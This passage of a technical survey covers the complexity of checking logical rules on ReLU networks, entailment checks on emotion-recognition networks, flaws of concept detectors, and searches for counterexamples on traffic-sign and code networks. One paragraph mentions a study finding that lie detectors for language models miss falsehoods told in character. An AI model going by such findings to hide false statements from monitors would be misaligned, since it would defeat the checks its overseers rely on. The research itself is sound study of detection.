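1. Three ReLU units together compute a function f that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers larger ones to 1.
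2. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The network computes f(2x − 1), which stands for "x is true", and f(1 − 2x), which stands for "x is false". At least one of the two is always 0, so no input can make a variable both true and false.
3. For each clause, the network adds up its three parts and applies f. The result can be 1 only if at least one part is above 0.
4. With q clauses, the output is max(0, sum of the clause values − (q − 1)), which reaches 1 only if all the clause values are 1.

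Here is the network's output for the two clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c":

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule to check is "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". The first row is a counterexample to this rule and also a solution of the two clauses. If a list of clauses has no solution, the output is 0 everywhere. This includes intermediate input values, because rounding them gives a true-or-false assignment that breaks some clause, and all three parts of that clause were already 0 before the rounding. So the rule holds exactly when the clauses have no solution. The network is only moderately larger than the list of clauses, so a fast way of checking rules on all networks would also be a fast way of solving 3SAT.

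The same network shows that typicality inclusions are also hard to check over all inputs. Applying T(C) to all inputs requires finding the highest degree that C reaches on any of them. For this network, the highest output is 1 if the clauses have a solution and 0 otherwise, so finding it is as hard as solving 3SAT. On a sample, the same step took 1,193 comparisons.

The other half of Wurm's proof shows that the problem is no harder than coNP. A counterexample might be a list of awkward real numbers, so Wurm instead proves that one exists by recording which ReLU units are active (have a positive weighted sum) and which of the rule's conditions hold. Once these are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a program can solve in polynomial time. But nobody knows in advance which units are active. The emotion network has 3,600 hidden units and so up to 2^3,600 patterns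 of active units, though many may not match any input.

Bollig translates ReLU networks into formulas of linear arithmetic that make these choices explicit. Each unit with weighted sum z and output y becomes the condition "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". The translation takes polynomial time, and all the difficulty comes from these either/or conditions.

Wurm's result is about the worst case. It shows that no method is fast for every network and every rule, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm (P = NP). The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, and a trained network may be much easier to reason about.

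Wurm proves that the question is also coNP-complete for networks whose inputs and units take only the values 0 and 1, so rounding to these values does not make it easy. Rules that compare two inputs are no harder in this sense than rules about one, because two copies of the network side by side act as a single network with twice as many inputs.

Wurm also shows that a finite set of rules about single inputs, however large, can determine a ReLU network's output everywhere only if the network computes a constant function. For any other network, one can alter the function slightly inside some small region without breaking any of the rules.

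### Networks with few inputs and few layers

The question becomes easier if the number of input variables and the number of layers are fixed. For example, a network with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU units has a graph made of straight pieces. The graph can bend only where a unit switches on or off, and a unit with weight w and constant b does so at x = −b/w. To check whether the output ever exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1, we only need to evaluate it at the bends and the two endpoints. With 600 hidden units, that is at most 602 points, and the answer holds for all the infinitely many values of x in that range.

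Grohe, Standke and colleagues generalise this idea in *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (2025). They compare two languages for asking questions about a network. One treats the network as a black box but can refer to all real numbers, as in "for every x, the output is below 1". The other is an abstract version of SQL, the standard database language. It can read and add up the network's weights, but can refer only to the network's units. Their main theorem is that, for networks with a fixed number of input units and layers, the SQL-like language can express every black-box question that uses only linear arithmetic. The proof divides the input space into cells on which the network is linear and describes each cell by a short list of units. Since SQL-like queries run in polynomial time, these questions about all inputs can also be answered in polynomial time.

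This does not contradict Wurm's theorem, because Wurm's networks need more inputs as the number of variables grows. In Grohe and colleagues' result, the polynomial's exponent also depends on the number of inputs. With 17 inputs, the 1,800 units in the emotion network's first hidden layer could divide the input space into up to 6 × 10⁴⁰ regions, far more than the 6¹⁷ combinations of rounded values. Grohe and colleagues call the known algorithms for black-box questions "notoriously complex" and treat the language of those questions mainly as a benchmark for what other languages can express.

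Fixing only the number of inputs is not enough. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, reports that deciding whether a network's output is ever different from 0 is NP-complete even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. Depth can make even a function of one number very complicated. Two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Each further fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the function's graph, so 20 folds produce more than a million. Grohe also describes a language with recursion that can evaluate networks of any depth and whose queries run in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, that language cannot express whether the output is ever different from 0.

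### A shorter translation into logic

A related problem is the size of a network's description in logic. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) translates ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz logic, whose "or" adds two truth degrees and caps the sum at 1. The networks take inputs between 0 and 1 and clip their outputs to the same range.

Two earlier methods could produce enormous formulas. One listed the linear pieces of the network's function by going through all patterns of active and inactive hidden units, so its running time doubled with each additional hidden unit. The other replaced each hidden unit with units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A unit whose output could reach 1.5 became two units, and one whose output could reach a billion became a billion and one, even though a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write.

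Preto and Finger instead rescale each unit, which keeps the number of units the same. They then describe each unit with a formula and side conditions that fix the values of auxiliary variables. For example, the side conditions "Z or Z or Z equals X" and "Z is at most 1/3" force Z to be a third of X. Further conditions link each unit's output to the next layer's inputs. The translation takes polynomial time and gives a description of polynomial size. In tests on randomly generated networks, it performed substantially better than both earlier methods.

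The question about all inputs remains hard even with a compact description. The networks in Wurm's proof are of the kind that Preto and Finger can translate. If a polynomial-time method could decide whether a rule follows from the translated formulas, one could solve 3SAT in polynomial time by translating Wurm's networks and applying the method. The new translation removes exponential work before the reasoning starts, which should help programs that verify networks by logical means, but the reasoning is still as hard as before in the worst case.

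## What did sample checks find in practice, and what did they miss?

The running example comes from an experiment that Bartoli and colleagues ran in 2022. They used photographs from RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 faces, each labelled with a basic emotion or a mixture of two. They kept the 4,283 images whose only label was surprise, fear, happiness or anger. Some of these emotions were much more common than others, so they removed images from the larger classes and added altered copies, such as rotated or flipped ones, to the smaller classes, ending up with 5,975 images. They used OpenFace to measure 17 muscle intensities in each image, then rescaled the intensities to match the distribution they expected from human coders.

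The trained network reached an F1 score of 0.744, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (for happiness, the share of faces classified as happy that are labeled "happy") with recall (the share of faces labeled "happy" that the network classifies as happy). Alviano and colleagues, who reported the experiment again in 2023, note that the data quality was not very high and that they left out other emotions to get reasonable accuracy. The network therefore makes many mistakes, and the sample check does not correct for them because it uses the network's outputs and ignores the labels. It counts a face as a typical happy face if the network rates it as very happy, even if the person is angry.

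The sample Δ was the test set of 1,194 images. That is almost exactly a fifth of 5,975, which suggests the researchers set it aside after adding the altered copies. If so, the sample may contain the same photograph more than once, and the counts below may overstate the number of different faces.

The rules follow a list of muscles and emotions that Waller and colleagues published in a psychology journal in 2008. For each rule, the table gives the number of counterexamples at four thresholds:

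| Emotion | Typical faces should show | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | Typical faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | raised inner brows, outer brows or upper eyelids | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 | 294 |
| Surprise | raised inner brows or upper eyelids, lowered lip corners, stretched lips or a dropped jaw | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 | 294 |
| Fear | raised inner brows, outer brows or upper eyelids, or lowered brows | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
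| Fear | any of the above, stretched lips or a dropped jaw | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| Happiness | a smile (au12) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 255 |
| Happiness | raised cheeks (au6) or a smile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 255 |
| Happiness | raised cheeks and a smile | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 | 255 |
| Happiness | raised inner brows (au1), raised cheeks, a smile or dimpled cheeks (au14) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 255 |
| Anger | lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids or tightened lips | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 | 212 |

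Together, the four emotions have 806 typical faces. No face counts twice, because the network's four outputs add up to 1, so only one can exceed 0.5. The other 388 faces, about a third of the sample, aren't typical of any emotion, so none of these rules tests them.

### Happiness

The rule T(happiness) ⊑ au12, "typical happy faces are smiling", holds at a threshold of 2/5. It has one counterexample at 3/5 and 35 at 4/5, so 34 faces smile to degree exactly 3/5, one step below the 4/5 threshold. The average degree of smiling across the 255 faces is above 4/5.

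Combining the rows for cheeks and smiles shows how the two features occur together:

| | Smile of at least 4/5 | Smile below 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheeks raised to at least 4/5 | 157 | 3 |
| Cheeks raised less | 63 | 32 |

Among the faces the network rates happiest, a strong smile often appears without strongly raised cheeks, but the reverse is rare. We would expect this if the smile were the network's main sign of happiness, but the counts cannot establish that it is.

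The strict rule "happy faces are smiling" and the strict version of the four-muscle rule both fail even at 1/5. A single barely happy face is enough to make them fail, such as a scowling face with outputs of 0.85 for anger and 0.15 for happiness and no measurable activity in the four muscles. Alviano and colleagues do not report how many such faces there are.

### Surprise and fear

Many of the network's surprised faces break the rule about brows and eyelids. Of the 294 typical ones, 54 (18%) have no measurable raising of the brows or upper eyelids, and 140 (48%) fail the rule at 4/5. The longer rule for surprise drops the outer brows and adds three movements of the mouth and jaw. Only 2 faces fail this longer rule at 1/5, so at least 52 of the 54 show at least one of those three movements. Similarly, 7 of the 45 typical fearful faces show none of the brow and eyelid movements, but all 7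 have stretched lips or a dropped jaw.

One explanation is that the network has learned to recognise surprise mainly from the mouth. Another is that OpenFace misses raised brows, for example under a fringe or a hat. The sample check cannot detect such errors, because it uses the same faulty measurements as the network. A third explanation is that surprised people in everyday photographs often raise their brows less than psychologists' descriptions suggest.

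Two further checks could help decide between these explanations. Looking at the 54 photographs would show whether the brows are raised. Running the rule on the faces people labelled as surprised, instead of the ones the network rates as most surprised, would show whether the pattern was already in the data.

The better results of the longer rules should also be read with care. Adding alternatives to an "or" can only make it easier to satisfy, and the longer surprise rule accepts any of five movements, so many angry or happy faces might satisfy it as well. Evaluating the same "or" on all 1,194 faces would give a baseline, but the published table does not include one.

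### The network as a knowledge base

The entailment check searches all discretised inputs for a counterexample, so it needs the whole network in a form that a logic program can reason about. That form is a knowledge base made up of the weighted typicality inclusions described earlier, one for each connection and each added constant.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, showed how to reason from such a knowledge base with an answer-set solver. This is a program that takes logical rules and finds the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. To check T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α, the solver has to do the following:

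1. It assigns each unit one of the values 0, 1/n, ..., 1.
2. It rejects the assignment if any unit's value differs from the rounded result that the unit would compute from its incoming values. For a network without loops, this leaves exactly one assignment for each combination of input values.
3. It finds the highest degree that C reaches in any remaining assignment.
4. It looks for an assignment in which C has that degree and D is too low. Such an assignment is a counterexample.

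If there is no counterexample, the knowledge base entails the rule, which means the rule holds for every discretised input. The solver does not have to try the combinations one by one, because once the values it has chosen so far break a condition, it can discard every assignment that contains them.

Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues note in *Verifying Properties of a MultiLayer Network for the Recognition of Basic Emotions* (2024) that this approach, unlike the sample check, applies only to multilayer networks.

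### A first demonstration on robots

Giordano and Theseider Dupré first tried the entailment check on networks for the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tasks from 1991 for comparing learning algorithms. Each task is to decide whether a robot belongs to a class. The robots have six features, such as head shape, body shape and jacket colour, each with two to four possible values. A network receives these values as 17 inputs, each 0 or 1.

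The network for problem 1, which has three hidden units, learned without error to accept robots that have a red jacket or whose head and body have the same shape. The solver proved that the typical accepted robots meet this condition, in less than 10 seconds for each of n = 1, 3, 5 and 9. It also refuted two stricter conditions, one that left out the red jacket and one that left out the case of an octagonal head and body, so the network had not learned either of these narrower rules.

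The solver also proved a rule for each hidden unit. For example, the inputs that activate one unit most strongly have a red jacket, or have neither a round head nor a round body. Such rules partly describe units that nobody has named.

The network for problem 3 learned from data with some wrong labels. It never accepts a robot that it should reject, but it rejects some that it should accept. The rule "typical rejected robots deserve rejection" fails for n = 1 and holds for n = 5. With n = 1, every output below 0.5 rounds to 0, so all rejected robots count as equally typical, including those rejected by mistake. With n = 5, only the robots with the lowest outputs are typical, and none of them was rejected by mistake. The result for n = 5 is correct, but it doesn't show that the network makes no wrong rejections.

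There are only 432 possible robots, so a sample check could have included all of them. The experiment was useful mainly because people already knew the right answers and could compare the solver's results with them.

### How hard the entailment check is

Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023) proved in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* that the problem is P^NP[log]-complete. P^NP[log] is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it can get instant answers to a number of NP questions that grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in this class.

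For the entailment check, some of the questions have the form "Does any input give C a degree of at least v/n?" With n = 5, three such questions are enough to find the highest degree, by halving the range each time. A fourth question is whether an input with that degree breaks the rule. In the published proof, 2n questions are instead asked at once, two for each possible degree of C, and the answers about degrees below the highest are ignored. Complexity theorists had already shown that asking many questions at once solves the same problems as asking a logarithmic number in turn.

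The hardness proof turns a list of logical clauses into a knowledge base. One unit's activation is the share of the clauses that an input makes true, and another unit is active if the number of true clauses is even. Applying T to the counting unit selects the inputs that make the most clauses true. The rule "typical inputs of the counting unit make an even number of clauses true" therefore holds exactly when the largest number of clauses that can be true together is even. Deciding whether that number is even is known to be P^NP[log]-complete.

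Typicality thus makes the question about all inputs harder in theory than the coNP-complete question that Wurm studied, unless the two complexity classes are the same. The practical difference may be small, since all known algorithms for either question take exponential time in the worst case.

To see how the solver copes in practice, the same paper tests it on networks with random weights, ten of each size. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes. These are the results for the more successful of two ways of writing the program:

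| Inputs | Units | Connections | Solved with 5 truth degrees | Solved with 10 truth degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 580 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,360 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 40 | 200 | 9,520 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 80 | 400 | 38,240 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Network size does not reliably predict whether the solver finishes. The solver solved as many networks with 400 units as with 100, so the outcome depends heavily on the particular weights. Using more truth degrees lowered the number of solved cases at every size.

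Later work extended the method's scope. In the journal version of the complexity paper, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2024) describe programs for knowledge bases with and without loops, and again test them on synthetic cases. *Weighted knowledge bases with typicality and defeasible reasoning* (Alviano, 2024) connects the knowledge bases to graphs of arguments with weighted links. The emotion networks from 2022 and 2023 are still the main networks trained on real data that this line of work has checked, and they are small by current standards.

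### The same rules under both checks

Alviano and colleagues compared the two checks on a separate network that only distinguishes happiness from other emotions. They used 8,835 images, with no altered copies, and the same 17 muscle intensities. The network has hidden layers of 50 and 25 units, one output, and an F1 score of 0.831. Its knowledge base contains 2,201 weighted rules, one for each of the 2,125 connections and 76 constants. The four-emotion network has about 1,300 times as many rules.

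The sample was a test set of 2,651 images, of which 390 were typical happy faces. With n = 5, the two checks gave these results:

| Typical happy faces show | Threshold | On the sample | On all discretised inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| raised inner brows, raised cheeks, a smile or dimpled cheeks | 1/5 | holds | holds (minutes) |
| | 2/5 | holds | no result in hours |
| | 3/5 | holds | no result in hours |
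| | 4/5 | fails | fails (seconds) |
| raised cheeks or a smile | 1/5 | holds | holds |
| | 2/5 | holds | not reported |
| | 3/5 | holds | fails |
| | 4/5 | fails | fails, because it fails at 3/5 |

None of the 390 typical faces breaks the rule "raised cheeks or a smile" at 3/5, but the solver found a combination of muscle intensities that does. For this combination, the rounded network gives its highest happiness rating even though the cheeks and the smile are both at 2/5 or below.

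The runs that did not finish were at the middle thresholds. Alviano and colleagues explain that a threshold is hardest to check when counterexamples are rare or absent and the search space is large. A counterexample to the four-muscle rule at 1/5 must have all four muscles at 0, so only the other 13 muscles can vary, which leaves 6¹³, or about 13 billion, combinations to rule out. At 3/5, each of the four muscles can have three values, so there are 81 times as many. There are even more at 4/5, but the solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, and it found one in seconds.

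A smaller network would have avoided much of this trouble. According to Alviano and colleagues, a single hidden layer of 8 units is enough for similar accuracy, and the solver can then check both rules in a few seconds, even though there are still 6¹⁷ combinations of inputs. They chose the larger network because its size fell within the range they had tested with random weights. Anyone who plans to run an entailment check therefore has a good reason to train the smallest network that is accurate enough.

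The scaling of the inputs also affects the results. Alviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenFace's unscaled intensities, which are generally lower. The four-muscle rule then held at 1/5, which took minutes to check, and failed at 2/5, which took seconds. Thresholds therefore can't be compared directly between experiments that prepare their data differently.

The two checks still work well together. Alviano and colleagues suggest using the sample check to guess the highest threshold at which a rule might hold for all inputs. In this experiment, starting the solver at 3/5 would have been reasonable, given the failures at 4/5 on the sample.

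### A face nobody makes, or one the sample lacked?

The counterexample at 3/5 may be a face that nobody makes, since the solver treats all 6¹⁷ combinations of intensities alike. The training data contained no such faces, so the network's output for them is close to arbitrary. Alviano and colleagues point out that the test set should be a good sample of the real world, and that a user may be satisfied with a rule that holds on the test set even if counterexamples exist elsewhere.

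It may also be a face that people do make but the sample lacks. A set of 390 typical happy faces can easily miss an unusual expression, or the face of someone with partial facial paralysis. (A later section discusses how rare a missed case is likely to be.) The network's input can also be wrong, because it consists of OpenFace's measurements rather than the face itself. If a hand covers someone's mouth, OpenFace might output a combination of intensities that no face could produce, and the network would still have to classify it.

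The solver can exclude combinations that people consider implausible. Alviano and colleagues assumed that a wrinkled nose (au9), a raised upper lip (au10) and a raised chin (au17) do not go with happiness, so they added a rule that sets these three muscle intensities to 0. This reduces the combinations from 1.7 × 10¹³ to 7.8 × 10¹⁰. After hours of computation, the solver proved the four-muscle rule at 3/5, the highest threshold at which it holds on the sample. It also proved "raised cheeks or a smile" at 2/5. They do not report whether the counterexample to this second rule at 3/5 disappears. If one remains, it must have raised inner brows or dimpled cheeks with an intensity of at least 3/5, since otherwise it would break the four-muscle rule too.

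The assumption behind this exclusion is questionable because people can wrinkle their noses when they laugh, so the excluded combinations are not all impossible. If the network gives its highest happiness rating to a face with a wrinkled nose and no smile, a check ought to find that mistake. Excluding the combination because it does not look happy assumes part of what the check is supposed to test. It would be safer to exclude only anatomically impossible combinations. The table of activations would also show whether any of the 390 typical faces has an activation above 0 for one of the three muscles.

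### Rounding inside the network

The counterexample could also be a product of rounding. A sample check runs the network at full precision and rounds only the recorded activations. Every unit in the entailment check passes a rounded value to the next layer, so the solver analyzes a slightly different network.

Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.29, and the output unit multiplies it by 10, subtracts 2.5 and applies the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The exact sum is 0.4 and the output is 0.60. With n = 5, the hidden activation rounds to the nearest fifth, 0.2, so the sum becomes −0.5 and the output 0.38. This output rounds to 2/5 instead of 3/5. With many incoming connections, the errors may cancel out or add up. If 25 hidden units each have a weight of 2 or −2, the sum can be off by up to 5, enough to move an output from 0.5 to 0.99.

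These errors shrink as n grows, but Alviano and colleagues note that activations can satisfy the rounded equations for some n without being a possible state of the original network, so a counterexample from the solver may not be a real one. A single run of the original network would show whether the happiness output is really above 0.9. The published account includes no such run. It also omits the counterexample's muscle intensities, so readers cannot judge whether a person could make that face.

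A proof from the solver is harder to confirm. It rules out counterexamples in the rounded network, but the original network might still break the rule, even on an input whose intensities are all multiples of 1/5. A larger n would reduce this risk, but more runs would never finish.

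## Do the concept labels mean what the rule says?

The emotion networks had a named unit for every concept in their rules. A traffic-sign network usually has no unit for "octagon", so checking a rule about octagons requires a concept detector. The result then depends on both the network and the detector, and the table may not show which one failed.

### How a linear detector works

Building a linear detector takes four steps.

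1. Someone collects example images that show the concept and others that do not.
2. They run these images through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations z of one layer.
3. A training program looks for a weight vector v and a constant b such that v·z + b is above 0 for images with the concept and below 0 for the others.
4. The logistic function turns this score into a truth degree, which goes into the table.

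Suppose a layer has two units and training gives v = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. An image with activations (0.9, 0.3) scores 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into 0.73. An image with activations (0.3, 0.6) scores −0.5, which becomes 0.38. The activations that score 0 form a flat boundary, and v is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the side where the concept is present.

A perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence that a detector has learned its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (*Probing the Probes*, 2025) trained detectors for 148 concepts, such as "building" and "dog", on a late layer of the image network ResNet50. For each concept, they used 50 images with it and 50 without. Every detector separated its training images perfectly, because the layer has far more activations than there were images. On new images, the detectors were right 81% of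 the time on average.

### Heads and limbs belong to a person

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) carried out an early rule check over such detectors in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*. They examined Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, two networks that draw boxes around people and other objects in photographs. Neither network has outputs for body parts, so the researchers attached detectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, which give a truth degree for each position in the image. The rule was that any pixel in one of these body parts must lie inside a predicted person.

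In trial runs, Gödel's "if a then b" caused many false alarms when both degrees were small, as in the earlier example of the barely happy face. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore read the rule as "not a, or b", which is max(1 − a, b) under the Gödel rules. For a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, this gives 0.90 instead of 0.05.

Averaged over the test photographs, the rule's truth degree was at least 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and between 0.975 and 0.988 for EfficientDet, depending on the logic and on whether the detectors were calibrated. But the detectors matched the human labels poorly. Of all the pixels that either the detector or the human labels marked as a given body part, both marked between 6% (ankles in EfficientDet) and 42% (eyes in Mask R-CNN).

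Weak detectors can produce such high averages because most pixels show no body part. If the rule is fully true on the 95% of pixels that are background and has an average truth degree of 0.5 on the rest, the overall average is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

A better test is whether violations indicate real mistakes, meaning people the network missed. One measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen faultless one, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 to 0.85 for single pixels but only 0.62 to 0.70 for whole images. For EfficientDet, the alarm threshold could be set so that at least 95% of alarms were right, but the alarm then caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

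Schwalbe and colleagues also looked at the photographs with the lowest scores. For Mask R-CNN, some showed partly hidden people whose boxes were too small. In others, the features of people seemed to be confused with those of animals and puppets. If a leg detector fires on a dog and the network reports no person, the network is correct and the detector's error caused the violation.

### How detector errors distort the count

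Suppose someone checks the rule "stop signs are octagonal" on 1,000 stop signs that the network labels correctly. The network encodes "octagon" for 990 of them, so there are 10 real violations. The detector misses 5% of the encoded octagons and fires falsely on 10% of the other signs:

| | Octagon encoded | Octagon not encoded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 940.5 | 1 | 941.5 |
| Detector does not fire | 49.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
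| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The check reports about 58 violations. Only 9 of them are real, and it hides the tenth.

If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the total. Let m be the share of encoded octagons that the detector misses, f the share of other signs on which it fires, and r the reported share of violations. The real share is then

(r − m) / (1 − m − f) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01.

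When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to the assumed miss rate. With an assumed rate of 4%, the formula gives a share of 2.2%, more than twice the real one, and with 6% it gives a negative number. The correction also does not identify which of the reported violations are real.

The problem is worse for a rule that must hold on every input, because one missed octagon makes it fail. Suppose a typicality inclusion covers only 50 signs and the network encodes all 50 octagons. A detector that misses each one independently with probability 5% will report at least one counterexample with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

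False firings matter most when the concept is in the "if" part. If a sample contains 9,000 signs that are not octagonal and the detector fires on 10% of them, the rule "octagonal signs are stop signs" gets 900 false violations, even if the network labels every sign correctly. Misses can hide real violations of this rule, since they remove octagonal signs from the test.

Nobody can observe directly whether a network encodes an octagon, so people measure a detector's errors against labels on the images. A measured miss rate of 5% may therefore include signs whose shape the network failed to encode. The check is supposed to find those failures, and correcting for them as if they were detector errors would hide them.

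### Detectors that read a different concept

The calculation above treats errors as random, but a detector can also be accurate because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by training detectors without any examples of the concept. For "horse", they trained an ordinary detector and collected images without horses in which it detected one. They then trained a second detector with these images labelled as horses. Across all 148 concepts, detectors trained this way were right 74% of the time, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The directions of the two kinds of detector were similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means identical. The cosine between the related concepts "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. Much of an ordinary detector's accuracy may therefore come from backgrounds and other accompanying features.

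More data helps with only part of the problem. A detector's direction depends partly on which random examples are used to train it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of this direction falls roughly as 1/N for N random examples, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical deviation. But if most horse pictures in a collection show grass, a larger sample from the same collection will still link horses to grass.

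*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that accuracy cannot detect this kind of mixture. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. One detector outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second outputs at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review, so both detectors separate the two groups perfectly. But only the second detector's output changes when the reviewer's opinion of the food changes.

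Klein then measured the effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained the detectors on reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time. In the Qwen detectors whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best one, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. For detectors that tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, changing the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the occupations.

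Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect. When such data aren't available, it helps to choose the detector that does best on conflicting cases, such as male nurses and female surgeons. In Qwen, this lowered the average effect of gender from 22% to 13%, and to 3% when the candidates included detectors from which Klein had first removed the gender direction. But this requires someone to think of gender first and label it.

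Truth detectors have a similar weakness. Language models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a detector trained on ordinary statements may detect likelihood instead of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many detectors miss false statements that a model makes while playing a character. To find out why, the study uses test questions for which a scoring rule rewards false answers, which makes the false answer more likely.

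Traffic signs have a correlation of this kind, because only signs with the word "STOP" are octagonal. Dankworth and Schwalbe therefore trained their detectors on 7,227 artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. The octagon detectors reached F1 scores of at least 0.97 in every network they tested. The detectors for the word "STOP" scored between 0.20 and 0.90 in networks with ordinary training, so a rule that uses the word is much less reliable than one that uses only the shape.

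### Searching for small changes that break a rule

In the October 2026 version of their work, written with Felix Mächtle and Thomas Eisenbarth, Dankworth and Schwalbe define a concept-based property as a logical expression over two separate sets of statements, one about concepts and one about the network's outputs. They prove that any such expression can be rewritten as a list of rules of the form

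(c₁ and c₂ and ...) ⇒ (l₁ or l₂ or ...),

all of which must hold. Each c is a concept or its negation, and each l is an output or its negation. "Stop signs are octagonal", for example, becomes "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign".

A sample check evaluates the property on given images. Dankworth and Schwalbe instead start from an image x and search for a small change ε that makes the property false at x + ε. Fuzzy logic makes this search practical because the property's truth degree changes gradually with the activations, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects it. They use a standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the truth degree while keeping the total change within a limit. PGD can miss counterexamples, so a failed search does not prove that none exist.

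An ordinary adversarial attack only tries to change the network's answer, which amounts to breaking a rule with no "if" part. Adding an "if" part makes success harder, because the set of outputs that count as a success can only shrink or stay the same. To break "red octagonal signs are stop signs", for example, the changed image must lose the label "stop sign" while the detectors still output "red" and "octagonal".

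The search can also succeed by changing a detector's output while the network's answer stays the same. An image that causes an error only in the octagon detector may reveal little about how the network recognises stop signs, so anyone who uses these counterexamples needs to know which output changed.

### Traffic signs with a planted shortcut

To test whether the search helps against shortcuts, Dankworth and Schwalbe planted one in a collection of German traffic signs. They pasted a rectangle of 5 × 5 pixels onto the left side of each 64 × 64 image, with a different colour for each class of sign. A network could then learn the colours and ignore the signs. They later retrained the networks on a half-and-half mixture of unchanged images and images from an attack. These are the average F1 scores on the original data:

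| Network | Ordinary training | Trained with rectangles | Then retrained on ordinary attacks | Then retrained on rule-breaking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Four of the five networks relied heavily on the rectangles, and retraining repaired all four. The choice of attack made little difference. As a control, Dankworth and Schwalbe also retrained on images altered to satisfy the rules better, and the vision transformer still reached 0.925. It scored 0.014 higher after retraining on rule-breaking attacks, about twice the variation between its runs. ResNet-8 scored 0.020 higher with rule-breaking attacks than with ordinary ones, but that difference is smaller than the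 variation between its own runs. Retraining on rule-breaking attacks also gave less protection against ordinary attacks, on which the vision transformer scored 0.676, compared with 0.885 after retraining on ordinary attacks.

The same team tried the idea on program code by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen-3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, to decide whether C functions have a security vulnerability. Five detectors read concepts such as "unsafe memory operation" and "bounds check" from its hidden layers, with AUROCs between 0.918 and 0.951. Under the rule, a function is vulnerable if it contains an unsafe memory operation and at least one of four problems: a risky size computation, a missing bounds check, an unchecked return value or an unchecked memory allocation.

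The team rewrote functions instead of shifting pixels, using changes that leave the functions' behaviour the same, such as renaming them or inserting comments and dead code. They then trained the model further on either rewrites that changed its answer or an equal number that changed whether the rule held. The average F1 score fell from 0.569 to 0.423 with the first set and rose to 0.587 with the second. The rise is well within the variation between runs (about 0.04), so the clearer result is that the second set avoided the drop caused by the first.

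### High compliance from a network that ignores the signs

Dankworth and Schwalbe also report rule compliance, the share of rules that hold, averaged over all images. It bears little relation to whether a network recognises the signs:

| Network and training | F1 | Rule compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, with rectangles | 0.132 | 0.869 |
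| Vision transformer, retrained on rule-breaking attacks | 0.939 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-8, ordinary | 0.831 | 0.941 |
| ResNet-8, with rectangles | 0.296 | 0.926 |
| ResNet-8, retrained on rule-breaking attacks | 0.881 | 0.936 |

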